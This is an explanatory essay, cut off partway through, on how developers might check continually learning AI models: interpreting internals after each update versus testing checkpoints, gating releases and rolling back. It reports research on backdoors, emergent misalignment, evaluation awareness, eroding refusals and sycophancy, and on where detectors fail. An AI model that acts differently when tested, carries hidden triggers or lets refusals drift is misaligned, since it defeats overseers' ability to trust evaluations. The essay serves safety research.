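# Interpreting every model update, or testing checkpoints and rolling back: costs and safety value

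## Updates, checkpoints and the ways to check them

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output for a given input. Training changes the weights. Most developers finish training, freeze the weights and test the model before releasing it, so users get the model that passed the tests. A few products now continue training after release, and each further change to the weights can mean that some of the test results no longer hold.

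Researchers disagree about how to keep such a system safe. One proposal is to examine the model after every change with interpretability tools, which help work out what a network's internal numbers do. Another, which takes fewer resources, is to test saved copies of the model at intervals, hold back new weights until they pass, and restore an older copy when something goes wrong.

### A coding assistant that keeps learning

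The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developer trains CodeBot on code repositories, evaluates it and deploys it. CodeBot then continues to train on programmers' reactions as they accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and this changes its weights. Any such change is an *update*. Learning after deployment is *continual learning*. The term sometimes includes learning that doesn't change the weights, but without further qualification it means learning that does.

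Suppose CodeBot refuses to write exploit code, and users sometimes object, in some cases truthfully, that they are security professionals testing their own systems. If training rewards whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually refuses less, although nobody attacked it or intended the change. The new training alters the same weights that store what it learned about refusing. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes stranger side effects. Rewarding one model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific dataset) on narrow kinds of misbehaviour has produced *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour well outside the subject of the training examples.

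Suppose the developer saves a copy of CodeBot's weights, called a *checkpoint*, on Monday. CodeBot trains on user reactions overnight, and on Tuesday the developer saves a second checkpoint and gives it tasks to test whether it will write malware and whether its code follows security guidelines. This is *checkpoint evaluation*, which means running behavioural tests on a saved version, at intervals or before release. A rule that Tuesday's weights can't reach users until they pass is a *deployment gate*. If Tuesday's weights pass and are released but cause problems on Thursday, the developer can replace them with Monday's checkpoint, which is called a *rollback*.

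Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. They are also less reliable when a model detects that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. For example, CodeBot might learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from evaluators, and answer them more cautiously than it would answer a programmer at work.

While CodeBot processes a prompt, its network computes a long series of intermediate numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read a property from the activations, such as whether the prompt is a harmful request. They can also subtract Monday's weights from Tuesday's to get the *weight difference*. It has one entry for every weight, and a person can learn little from the raw numbers. *Model diffing* means comparing the internals of two checkpoints to find out what changed. *Per-update interpretability*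 means examining the weights or activations after every update to see what that update did.

Both kinds of check can give wrong results. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless updates that a check flags as harmful, and it matters more when a developer checks more updates. At a rate of 1%, checking five harmless updates a day produces a false alarm about every three weeks, while checking a thousand produces about ten a day.

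### Four things called an update

The number of updates a system goes through in a day ranges from well under one to millions, depending on which changes to the weights one counts.

The smallest update is an optimizer step. The optimizer is the part of the training program that uses a set of examples to calculate how far to move each weight, then moves them all once. At an assumed pace of one step every thirty seconds, a training job would take 2,880 steps a day, though learning from live users may well be slower. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe retraining a coding model at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. They report that the signal from users is noisy and needs large batches of data before progress shows. At an assumed pace of ten large steps every five hours, a job would take about fifty a day.

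Developers usually run a batch of steps before saving a checkpoint to ship. Cursor can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

A released version has a public name and number. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) and Grok 4.6 five weeks later (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). The gap can be shorter. Last Week in AI (2026) lists coverage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and of GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. These gaps imply roughly 0.03 to 0.14 releases a day for one developer.

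Developers can also update a model for individual users with adapters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the main model's weights frozen and trains a small set of extra weights, the adapter, on top of them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, one adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video. A company could plausibly keep one that size for every customer. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that if models develop according to how individuals use them, there will be at least as many models as users. Retraining nightly for a million users would mean a million updates a day.

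| What "update" means | Rough number per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One optimizer step | Tens to thousands | Assumed training pace |
| A batch of steps | Up to about 5 | Cursor's Composer model |
| A released version | 0.03 to 0.14 | 2026 releases at SpaceXAI and OpenAI |
| A personal adapter | 1 per user, so 1 million for a million users | Assumed nightly retraining |

Suppose a check takes one machine ten minutes. Checking every released version then takes almost no machine time, and checking five batches a day takes fifty minutes. Checking 2,880 optimizer steps takes twenty machines running all day, and checking a million adapters takes about 7,000. Two people who disagree about whether a developer can realistically inspect "every update" may have different kinds of updates in mind.

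Pacchiardi and colleagues write that a continually learning system should ideally be tested after each adaptation step, but that this is infeasible where adaptation is frequent and specific to each user. Their conclusion seems right for personal adapters, and for optimizer steps at the faster pace. It is too pessimistic for a product with five batches a day, since Cursor already tests each new checkpoint before shipping it.

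### Learning in context, in memory and in the weights

A system can also change its behaviour without any change to its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning into three levels according to where the system stores what it has learned.

In-context learning lasts for one session. If a programmer tells CodeBot to indent with tabs, it does so until the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system writes to and consults in later sessions. ChatGPT's memory works like this, and so do the files of "skills" that some coding agents keep. Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights (the definition also includes changes to an agent's architecture), and the changes persist across sessions. A system can combine these kinds of learning. Stored notes and weight changes can each be specific to one user or shared by everyone who uses the model.

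In the paper's notation, a system after turn *t* of session *s* has an internal state *z*, which can include its weights, its memories and earlier inputs and outputs. The system draws its response to an input *x* from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*), so a change in *z* can change the response to the same input. In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value.

An update changes only one component of *z*, the weights. If CodeBot saves a note that a certain user is a security tester who needs no warnings, it will treat that user differently from then on without any change to its weights. Someone whose safety work covered only the weights would miss this. A person can read the note and delete it, however. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

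Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude developers' new model versions and user-requested fine-tuning from their definition of continual learning because neither is continuous or autonomous. An adapter that retrained itself on a user's corrections would count, but one trained once at the user's request would not. Both change weights, so someone may want to check either update. The goblins and the emergent misalignment came from deliberate training by people, not from continual learning.

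### Which deployed systems change their weights

As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory has announced a general-purpose model whose weights change continuously from live use. Cursor, which now has the same owner as a frontier laboratory, comes closest with a line of specialised coding models.

The direct statements on whether general-purpose models learn from use are getting old. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released one that could update itself through everyday use. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described deployed Claude and GPT-4 models as learning nothing from their conversations, and judged continual learning at scale to be some way off for frontier models. Transformer and an online essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, give the same account. What Claude appears to remember about a user is kept in a separate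 database that the model can consult, so it belongs at the storage level.

Cursor, by contrast, was already updating its own Tab model several times a day in 2025, according to Wilf-Townsend. In 2026 Cursor described doing much the same with Composer, its model that edits code and runs commands. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX has since completed a $60 billion purchase of the company. The group that develops Grok therefore also owns a product whose weights have been updated by learning from its users. Composer 2.5 was still in service on 5 November 2026, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) logged a fault in it, but it is unclear whether its weights still change every few hours.

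Grok itself seems to be trained in the conventional way, before release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens (fragments of text) from Cursor data, including records of how developers work with coding agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model and a longer training run. What users do still affects the weights, but through one large update that the developer has time to test.

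A laboratory could change a model without changing its name. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so the lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence that a model has not changed.

Other forms of weight-level learning exist at smaller scale. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini models, according to Transformer, though this is fine-tuning on request. Google's Titans, a research architecture, keeps its core model frozen but updates the weights of a small memory module in real time when it receives surprising input. HOPE, another Google research model, updates some layers faster than others, but its largest version has only 1.3 billion parameters. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some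 form of learning from use, which can mean correcting instructions or revising memories as well as adding new training data.

### What to examine, and how often

Arguments about checking updates often treat two choices as one: whether to examine a model's behaviour or its internals, and whether to check after every update or only at intervals. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts behavioural evaluations, which happen at checkpoints because they are expensive, with interpretability checks that could run on every batch of updates. A developer can make the two choices separately, which gives four combinations.

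| | After every update | At intervals or before release |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | A test suite after each update | Checkpoint evaluation |
| **Internals** | Per-update interpretability | Probes or model diffing on saved checkpoints |

The option of using interpretability only at checkpoints is easy to overlook. A developer who compares the internals of Monday's and Tuesday's CodeBot before releasing Tuesday's gets some of the benefit of inspecting internals without examining every step in between. If damage to CodeBot's refusals shows up in its activations before its behaviour, a check at the end of the day may catch it as well as a check after every step would. But the comparison alone won't show which step caused the damage, and if the new weights are already serving users, it comes too late for that day's conversations.

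Where a practice belongs in the table again depends on what "update" means. Cursor's tests cover every batch of steps, so they belong on the left if an update is a batch, but they happen only at intervals if an update is a single optimizer step. Gates and rollbacks can be used with all four combinations, since a developer can hold back or withdraw weights because of either a bad probe reading or a failed test.

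Four points remain in dispute in the choice between inspecting every update and relying on checkpoints. The first is whether a developer has the computing power and staff time to inspect every update, and can accept the delay. The second is whether internal inspection finds harmful changes that behavioural tests miss. The third is whether a probe, or any other internal measurement made for one version of a model, still measures the same thing after the weights change. The fourth is whether restoring the old weights undoes the harm that the newer ones did while they were in use.

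## The case for inspecting every update from the inside

Fazl Barez argued for interpreting every model update in the January 2026 essay on CodeBot for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The essay compares behavioural evaluation to a driving test in which an examiner watches the car for an hour and grants a licence if it doesn't crash. A model that keeps learning is like a car that modifies its own engine after the test, so Barez would check whether the brakes are still connected to the wheels. For CodeBot, this means checking whether the mechanisms that produce refusals are still in the network, as well as testing whether it refuses a set of prompts.

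### A short list of things to check

A mechanism here means a set of features, which are patterns in the activations that represent something (such as a request for malware), together with the connections through which they affect the output. Two of Barez's three reasons for monitoring mechanisms directly are efficiency and timing. Nobody can test every prompt, but if researchers had identified the features that implement refusal (a hypothetical 50, for example), they could check those after each update. Internal checks could also run on every batch of updates, not only at checkpoints.

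The last reason is that inspection can give early warning of a change that tests miss. Suppose CodeBot refuses whenever an internal refusal signal exceeds 5, and the prompts in the test suite produce a signal of 9. After CodeBot has learned from users for a month, the same prompts produce only 6. CodeBot still refuses them all, so its test results haven't changed, but a cleverly worded request that used to produce 7 now produces 4 and gets an answer. Measuring the signal on the test prompts would have shown that it had fallen by a third.

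Barez also sees a problem with running behavioural tests more often. A system that learns from its conversations may learn from the tests too, and get better at passing them without getting safer. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because a developer can usually keep test conversations out of the training data.

The essay acknowledges that "We don't have these tools yet." Researchers can map a circuit in one fixed set of weights, but they have no mature way to follow it while the model learns. Barez calls the missing field "differential interpretability", which would let a developer check whether a safety feature had survived the last million updates. The proposal also assumes that interpretability will become good and cheap enough to run continuously, with software doing most of the inspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey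 of the field, also found it unclear whether current methods are suited to the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

The list of 50 features helps with damage to known safety mechanisms, but an update can also add something new that nobody would have listed, such as goblins. Most of the methods researchers have built compare two versions of a model and look for what training added, so they fill this gap in Barez's proposal but leave part of the proposal undone. They range roughly from the least demanding, which needs only the weights, to others that require training a second network.

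### Comparing the weights

A raw weight difference means little to a person, but a developer can compare it with the differences that known kinds of training produce. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do this with a method called TRACE. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on prompts paired with the answers it should give. TRACE works as follows:

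1. Take a trusted base model and fine-tune separate copies on one kind of data each. Some copies learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and some learn ordinary chat, mathematics and coding. The full set has 16 copies of each kind.
2. Subtract the base weights from each copy, and average the differences within each kind. The average for the harmful copies is the harmful reference, *H*. The midpoint of the other two averages is the harmless reference, *N*.
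3. Compute the weight difference *U* of the model under examination, and find the two numbers *a* and *b*, neither of them negative, that make *aH* + *bN* as close as possible to *U*. Formally, choose *a* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ 0 to minimise ‖*U* − *aH* − *bN*‖².
4. Compute the score s_H = *a* / (*a* + *b*). (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose the best fit to Tuesday's CodeBot is 0.3 parts harmful reference and 0.6 parts harmless reference. Then s_H = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33. If longer training doubled both numbers, s_H would stay at 0.33, because it depends on the ratio of the two and not on the size of the update.

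When Bao and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, runs with no harmful examples scored 0.103 on average, and runs with only harmful examples scored 0.849. CodeBot's score therefore doesn't mean that a third of its training examples were harmful. A developer has to score some clean runs first to learn what a normal score is.

The fit also ignores any part of the update that resembles neither reference. Suppose weight differences had only three entries, with *H* = (1, 0, 0) and *N* = (0, 1, 0). Updates of (0.3, 0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.6, 5) would both score 0.33, although most of the second update is in a direction that neither reference covers.

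Bao and colleagues ran the main experiment on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. They mixed harmful and benign examples in 19 proportions, from 0% to 100% harmful, and trained each model ten times on each mixture, for 760 runs in all. The score rose with the proportion of harmful examples almost without exception (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992).

They report how well the score separates harmful from benign training as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TRACE reached 0.718 when 1% of the examples were harmful, 0.843 at 2%, 0.995 at 5% and 1.000 from 10% upwards. Each run had only 100 examples, so 1% means a single harmful example, which the model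 saw about 16 times during training. An AUROC doesn't give a false alarm rate, because that depends on the score at which the developer chooses to raise an alarm. At 0.718, any choice will either miss many harmful updates or flag many harmless ones.

Two of the controls matter for a system like CodeBot. In one, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, with compliant answers for one model and refusals for the other. TRACE separated these even better, with an AUROC of 0.843 at 1% and 0.998 at 5%. So security researchers who merely ask CodeBot about exploits should not set off the alarm, provided that training doesn't reward CodeBot for complying. In the other, they measured only how far the weights had moved, and got an AUROC of 0.605 at 5%. Barez's essay suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that was evaluated.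 If that means distance in the weights, this result is evidence against the proposal, because harmless training also moves the weights a long way.

The score depends more on the proportion of harmful examples than on their number. This is a problem for a busy product, where a few hundred harmful examples could go undetected among a night's worth of ordinary ones. A larger test, with 10,000 examples per run and the original references, is somewhat reassuring. Scores still rose with the harmful proportion in both models tested, and in all six matched pairs with 1% harmful examples, the compliant model scored higher than the refusing one.

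Bao and colleagues also checked the score against behaviour by attacking 300 checkpoints with adversarial prompts. Checkpoints with higher scores gave in more often, with rank correlations between 0.716 and 0.931. Much of this correlation came from the kind of training and how long it had run. With both held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.30 and 0.52 for three models and to −0.18 for Mistral. The score is better evidence of what a model was trained to do than of how dangerous a particular checkpoint has become.

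TRACE did much worse on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers whenever a nonsense word was present. With the original references the AUROC was 0.232, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the backdoored models usually looked safer than the clean ones. Adding a third reference, built from 24 backdoored training runs per model, raised it to an average of 0.721, ranging from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen. Using eight reference runs instead of 24 gave only about 0.35. TRACE relies on someone having thought to train a reference for each kind of harm, and a behavioural test suite has much the same weakness.

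The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Cursor trains Composer, the product most like CodeBot, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the right answers. Nobody knows whether TRACE would work on a model trained that way. Most of the tests scored complete training runs. A few scored checkpoints partway through, the earliest after ten optimizer steps, and none scored a single step. Most of the runs also trained small LoRA adapters. The results are therefore more relevant to personal adapters and batches of steps than to individual steps.

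Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, need no labelled references. They use singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra that breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. For the weight difference Δ*W* of one layer,

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

where σ₁ is the largest strength, σ₂ the next largest, and so on. When an activation *a* enters the layer, the update changes the layer's output by σ₁(*v*₁·*a*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂·*a*)*u*₂ + …, so the first few directions *u* account for the largest changes. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

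They then run ordinary conversations through the new model and record how closely its activations align with each direction, noting the highest and lowest values. If a later conversation falls outside the recorded range, the system flags it and widens the range. On backdoored models, the system flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts in most configurations, and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The exception was one model on which it caught only 66.67%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, and Zhong and Raghunathan got a much better result after changing them.

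False alarms become rare as conversations accumulate. If the conversations arrive in random order, each of the first *n* is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a model with 32 layers, which has 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 conversations, although the measured rates were already below 1% with the data the researchers used. Each update produces a new weight difference and therefore a new set of directions, so a developer would have to recalibrate every time, perhaps by replaying stored conversations.

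This method flags conversations and doesn't assess the update as a whole. It can catch a backdoor the first time someone uses the trigger, but it can't find one whose trigger never appears in the traffic, so it can't clear an update before release.

Inspecting an update from the inside can still help people find out what it taught the model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, collected the ten conversations that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise each set in a few words. People then looked through a sample of the summaries. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other models had one or two. In a test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

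Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with an adapted version of this method, which did no better than chance at 5% harmful examples (an AUROC of 0.484). They had removed the live conversations and applied the method to different matrices, so the result is weak evidence about the original, but it does suggest that the directions are not much use by themselves.

### Comparing the activations

To see which prompts an update affects, a developer can run the same prompts through the old and new versions and compare the activations at the same layer. Weight differences don't show this directly.

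The simplest comparison uses a direction whose meaning is already known. To get a refusal direction, for example, researchers can take the average activations on prompts that the old model refuses and subtract the average on prompts that it answers, then scale the result to length 1. Call this direction *v*. For *n* fixed prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the average shift is

shift = (1/*n*) × Σ *v* · (*h*_new(*x*ᵢ) − *h*_old(*x*ᵢ))

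where *h*(*x*) is the activation on prompt *x*. Suppose activations had two entries and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). If a prompt gives (4, 3) in Monday's CodeBot and (3, 2) in Tuesday's, the difference is (−1, −1) and the shift is −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4. Tuesday's version has moved away from refusal on that prompt. Persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as flattery, can be used in the same way.

This method is the closest one here to Barez's list of 50 features. With 50 known directions, a developer gets 50 numbers after each update. Someone first has to find the directions and choose prompts on which they matter.

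The developer must also decide which older version to compare with. Suppose each night's training lowers the refusal signal by 0.1, and an alarm goes off when the signal has fallen by more than 0.5. The alarm will never go off if the developer compares each version only with the previous night's. Comparing with the version that passed the original safety tests sets it off on the sixth night, but doesn't show which night's training caused the drop, and by then the difference also includes everything useful the model has learned. Making both comparisons seems sensible. Most published tests compare only a fine-tuned model with a trusted base, so they don't show how well a check would work after hundreds of updates in a row.

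Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes a method that needs no known direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature has a meaning that a person can recognise. Parekh trains the autoencoder on the base model, encodes the difference between the old and new activations, removes the features that mostly reflect style and formatting, and measures how much is left:

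*S*(*x*) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(*h*_new(*x*) − *h*_old(*x*))))‖²

Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder, and mask sets the style features to zero. The final score is the average over 10 to 30 prompts. A score well above that of a clean fine-tuning run raises an alarm.

Parekh fine-tuned a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on medical advice that was partly harmful. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every proportion of harmful advice tested, including 1%. A comparison method, which exaggerates the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs and then looks for harmful text, found nothing until the proportion reached 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text did not raise CANARY's score. This is the sort of early warning that Barez hoped for, although the comparison involved only one output-based method and 30 prompts, and a determined tester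 might have found the problem sooner. CANARY did no better than a simple comparison of the two models' output probabilities on a separate task, picking out individual harmful prompts.

The results were weaker elsewhere. The AUROC was about 0.82 on SmolLM2, whose scores varied widely even after clean training. It was between 0.82 and 0.86 when the harmful training went into a very small LoRA adapter, which suggests the method would be less reliable for checking personal adapters. Bao and colleagues had no official code, so they rebuilt CANARY from its description and got AUROCs of 0.548 with 1% harmful examples and 0.650 with 5%. They used larger models and LoRA adapters, so some of the gap is to be expected. But a perfect score on a half-billion-parameter model needs a successful replication before a developer relies on it.

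CANARY's features can also help repair a model. After Parekh suppressed the features that had changed most, harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%, with no measurable loss of fluency. But the method requires a trusted base model, and it may not be obvious which version to trust in a system that has been learning for months.

### Learning a dictionary for both versions

CANARY's dictionary describes the old model, so it might have no entry for a concept that the update introduced. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a tool that can learn a single dictionary for both versions.

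Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, give the steps. Feed the same text to both models and record the activations at one layer, *x*_old and *x*_new. Each model has its own encoder matrix *E*, which turns its activations into a long list of candidate features. Average the two lists, and keep only the strongest entries:

*z* = keep-largest(½(*E*_old *x*_old + *E*_new *x*_new))

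Each model also has its own decoder matrix *D*, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list *z*, as *D*_old *z* and *D*_new *z*. Training adjusts all four matrices until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones.

Every feature *i* ends up with one decoder vector for the old model, *d*_old, and one for the new model, *d*_new. Comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature:

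*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*_old‖ / (‖*d*_old‖ + ‖*d*_new‖)

An *R* near 0.5 means that both versions use the feature, near 1 that only the old version does, and near 0 that only the new one does. If the feature's length is 1 in the old version and 3 in the new one, *R* is 0.25, so the feature is mostly the new model's. In principle, *R* can identify both what the update removed, such as a refusal feature with *R* near 1, and what it added, which would have *R* near 0.

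The ordinary crosscoder often misses small changes. It can use only a limited number of features at a time, and training favours those that help most to reconstruct the activations. A feature for a new behaviour that appears on few prompts contributes almost nothing to reconstruction. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and add a second training objective, which is to predict the difference between the two models' activations from those features alone. They also train on answers written by each model, so that the effects of fine-tuning appear more often.

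They tested this on ten models with deliberately planted faults, such as false beliefs or emergent misalignment. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version, read the texts that activated them most strongly, and tried steering (adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model answers). In one misaligned model, the top feature responded to sexualised role-play, manipulation and risky finance. The method reliably found features that controlled the planted behaviour. It did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which works directly from the raw activation differences without learning a dictionary. The dictionary has not been shown to catch more, but it gives a list of separate features to examine.

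The work has to be repeated for each pair of models. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens of text per pair. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen. It used 100 million pairs of activations, and then used steering to test the features that looked relevant to behaviour. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start from a dictionary of the model before fine-tuning and train that dictionary further to see which features change. This seems to suit a model that keeps learning better, because there is always an earlier dictionary to start from.

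*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also follows features, but over a longer period, using crosscoders to match them across many snapshots from a model's original training. It comes closest to what Barez calls differential interpretability. But the method analyzes a collection of existing snapshots, so to inspect a new update, a developer would have to add its snapshot to the collection and train the crosscoder again.

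Features that belong to only one model are the ones an auditor most wants to read, but they can also be the hardest to read. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on a large share of inputs and to mix several meanings. A developer may be able to tell from a ranked list of them that something has changed, but not what.

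### Putting the change into words

Some newer tools produce a description in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The prompt to this oracle contains placeholder symbols followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

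*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it answers questions about hidden instructions the other model had received, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after the activations. To examine an update, Karvonen and colleagues run one prompt through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtract the activations. They give the oracle the difference and ask it to describe what is happening in the text. Both versions receive the same prompt, so the answer should mostly reflect what fine-tuning changed. A second AI model then uses the answer to guess what the training was about.

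On models trained to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, this system scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as the Activation Difference Lens. A score of 2 means the system identified the subject of the training, for example risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Outside their narrow subject, most of these models behaved well, so a higher score may not have been possible.

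Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle only on the base model's activations, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions without retraining. Skipping retraining is useful when the weights change every night, and it could make an oracle cost less per update than a crosscoder.

But the oracle's answers are not reliable enough to act on alone. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong and gives an answer even when it has little evidence. In another test, a model had learned to hide a secret word, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The scaling step also presents every difference to the oracle at the same strength, so a trivial update can produce as vivid a description as a serious one. Routine checks therefore need another measurement to establish whether a change is large enough to matter.

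It is also hard to tell how much an oracle reads from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, which requires no insight into the model. The paper proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injected signal.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a way to get a fine-tuned model to report its own change in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained 4,760 small weight differences, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic only after it was given a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train one LoRA adapter, intended to make the fine-tuned model correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100 weight differences, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the adapter scored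 4.76 out of 5 for how close its answers were to the true topic. The score was 1.21 when the model was asked the same question without the adapter, and 1.38 when the topic was inferred from 20 ordinary questions.

This is an impressive result on a narrow task. The adapter still did well when the trigger was an invisible space instead of a code. But when Goel and colleagues applied it to models trained on news stories and asked for the headline, it scored 1.25, compared with 4.22 for a separate adapter trained for that purpose. A developer would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect and have thousands of labelled examples of it, which is hard to do when the worry is a change that nobody expected.

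The method also failed to recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that this task may be harder in principle, just as it is harder to find the password that makes a program print something than to see what the program can print. An auditor could therefore learn that an update had taught CodeBot to insert insecure code without knowing when it would do so.

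### What people still have to do

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | A trusted base and reference training runs | One score per update | Choose which harms to train references for; set the alarm level |
| Watch the Weights | Both sets of weights and real conversations | Flagged conversations | Read them and decide whether they matter |
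| Projection onto a known direction | Both versions, fixed prompts and the direction | One number per direction | Find the directions; decide how much change is acceptable |
| CANARY | A trusted base, prompts, a dictionary and a clean run to compare with | One score per update | Find out what caused a high score |
| Crosscoders | Both versions and a large amount of text | A ranked list of features | Name the features and test them by steering |
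| Activation oracles | A trained oracle and activations from both versions | Answers in words | Check whether the answers are true |
| Goel and colleagues' adapter | Thousands of labelled weight differences | A short description | Confirm it, and look for any trigger |

Software can do some of the work in the last column, as it did when GPT-5.1 labelled the directions for Zhong and Raghunathan. The number of alarms is harder to reduce with software. Parekh sets CANARY's alarm at a level that should flag fewer than 2.5% of clean updates. At that limit, a product with five harmless updates a day would have a false alarm about every eight days, which one engineer could investigate. A company that retrained a million personal adapters every night would have 25,000 false alarms a day.

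Even a correct alarm may not mean that anything has gone wrong. Suppose the developer deliberately trains CodeBot to help verified security testers with exploit code. The refusal signal will fall on many of the same prompts as it would if user complaints had weakened CodeBot's refusals. No measurement of the weights or activations can show which of these changes the developer wanted. Someone has to write down beforehand which refusals CodeBot must keep, and compare the change with that list.

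## The case for testing checkpoints, gating releases and rolling back

A developer who has a written list of the refusals that CodeBot must keep can skip the internal measurements and test a checkpoint by making the requests on the list and seeing whether CodeBot refuses. This doesn't require a theory of how the network produces refusals. A model harms people through what it writes and does, so a change in the weights that never affects either is harmless, and a behavioural test can in principle detect a change that does.

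Regulators already approve drugs mainly by judging whether they are safe and effective, even if nobody fully understands how they work. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) make this comparison in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, where they designed approval rules for medical software that keeps changing. The rules treat a simple formula and a neural network alike.

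A rollback can undo a harmful update without anyone explaining what went wrong. Restoring Monday's weights removes whatever Tuesday's training added, whether the cause was a malicious example, a badly designed reward or a bug in the training code. This is a considerable advantage while nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights directly. In 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT after an update made it flatter users too much.

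A rollback also makes old test results valid again. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update their own weights, argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals refer to one exact set of weights, so an update puts them out of date. They apply again as soon as the developer restores an identical copy of the tested weights, whereas a repaired version of the new weights would need new tests.

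Tests can miss the prompts that matter, and evaluation awareness can distort their results, so a good procedure includes continued checks once people are using the model.

### From candidate to full release

A full version of the procedure has five steps:

1. **Train a candidate.** The developer trains a copy of the current weights and saves the result as a checkpoint. Users keep getting the current version.
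2. **Test it.** The developer runs the same tests on the candidate, the current version and a fixed baseline, usually the version that passed the original safety review. The developer sets the pass marks before seeing any results.
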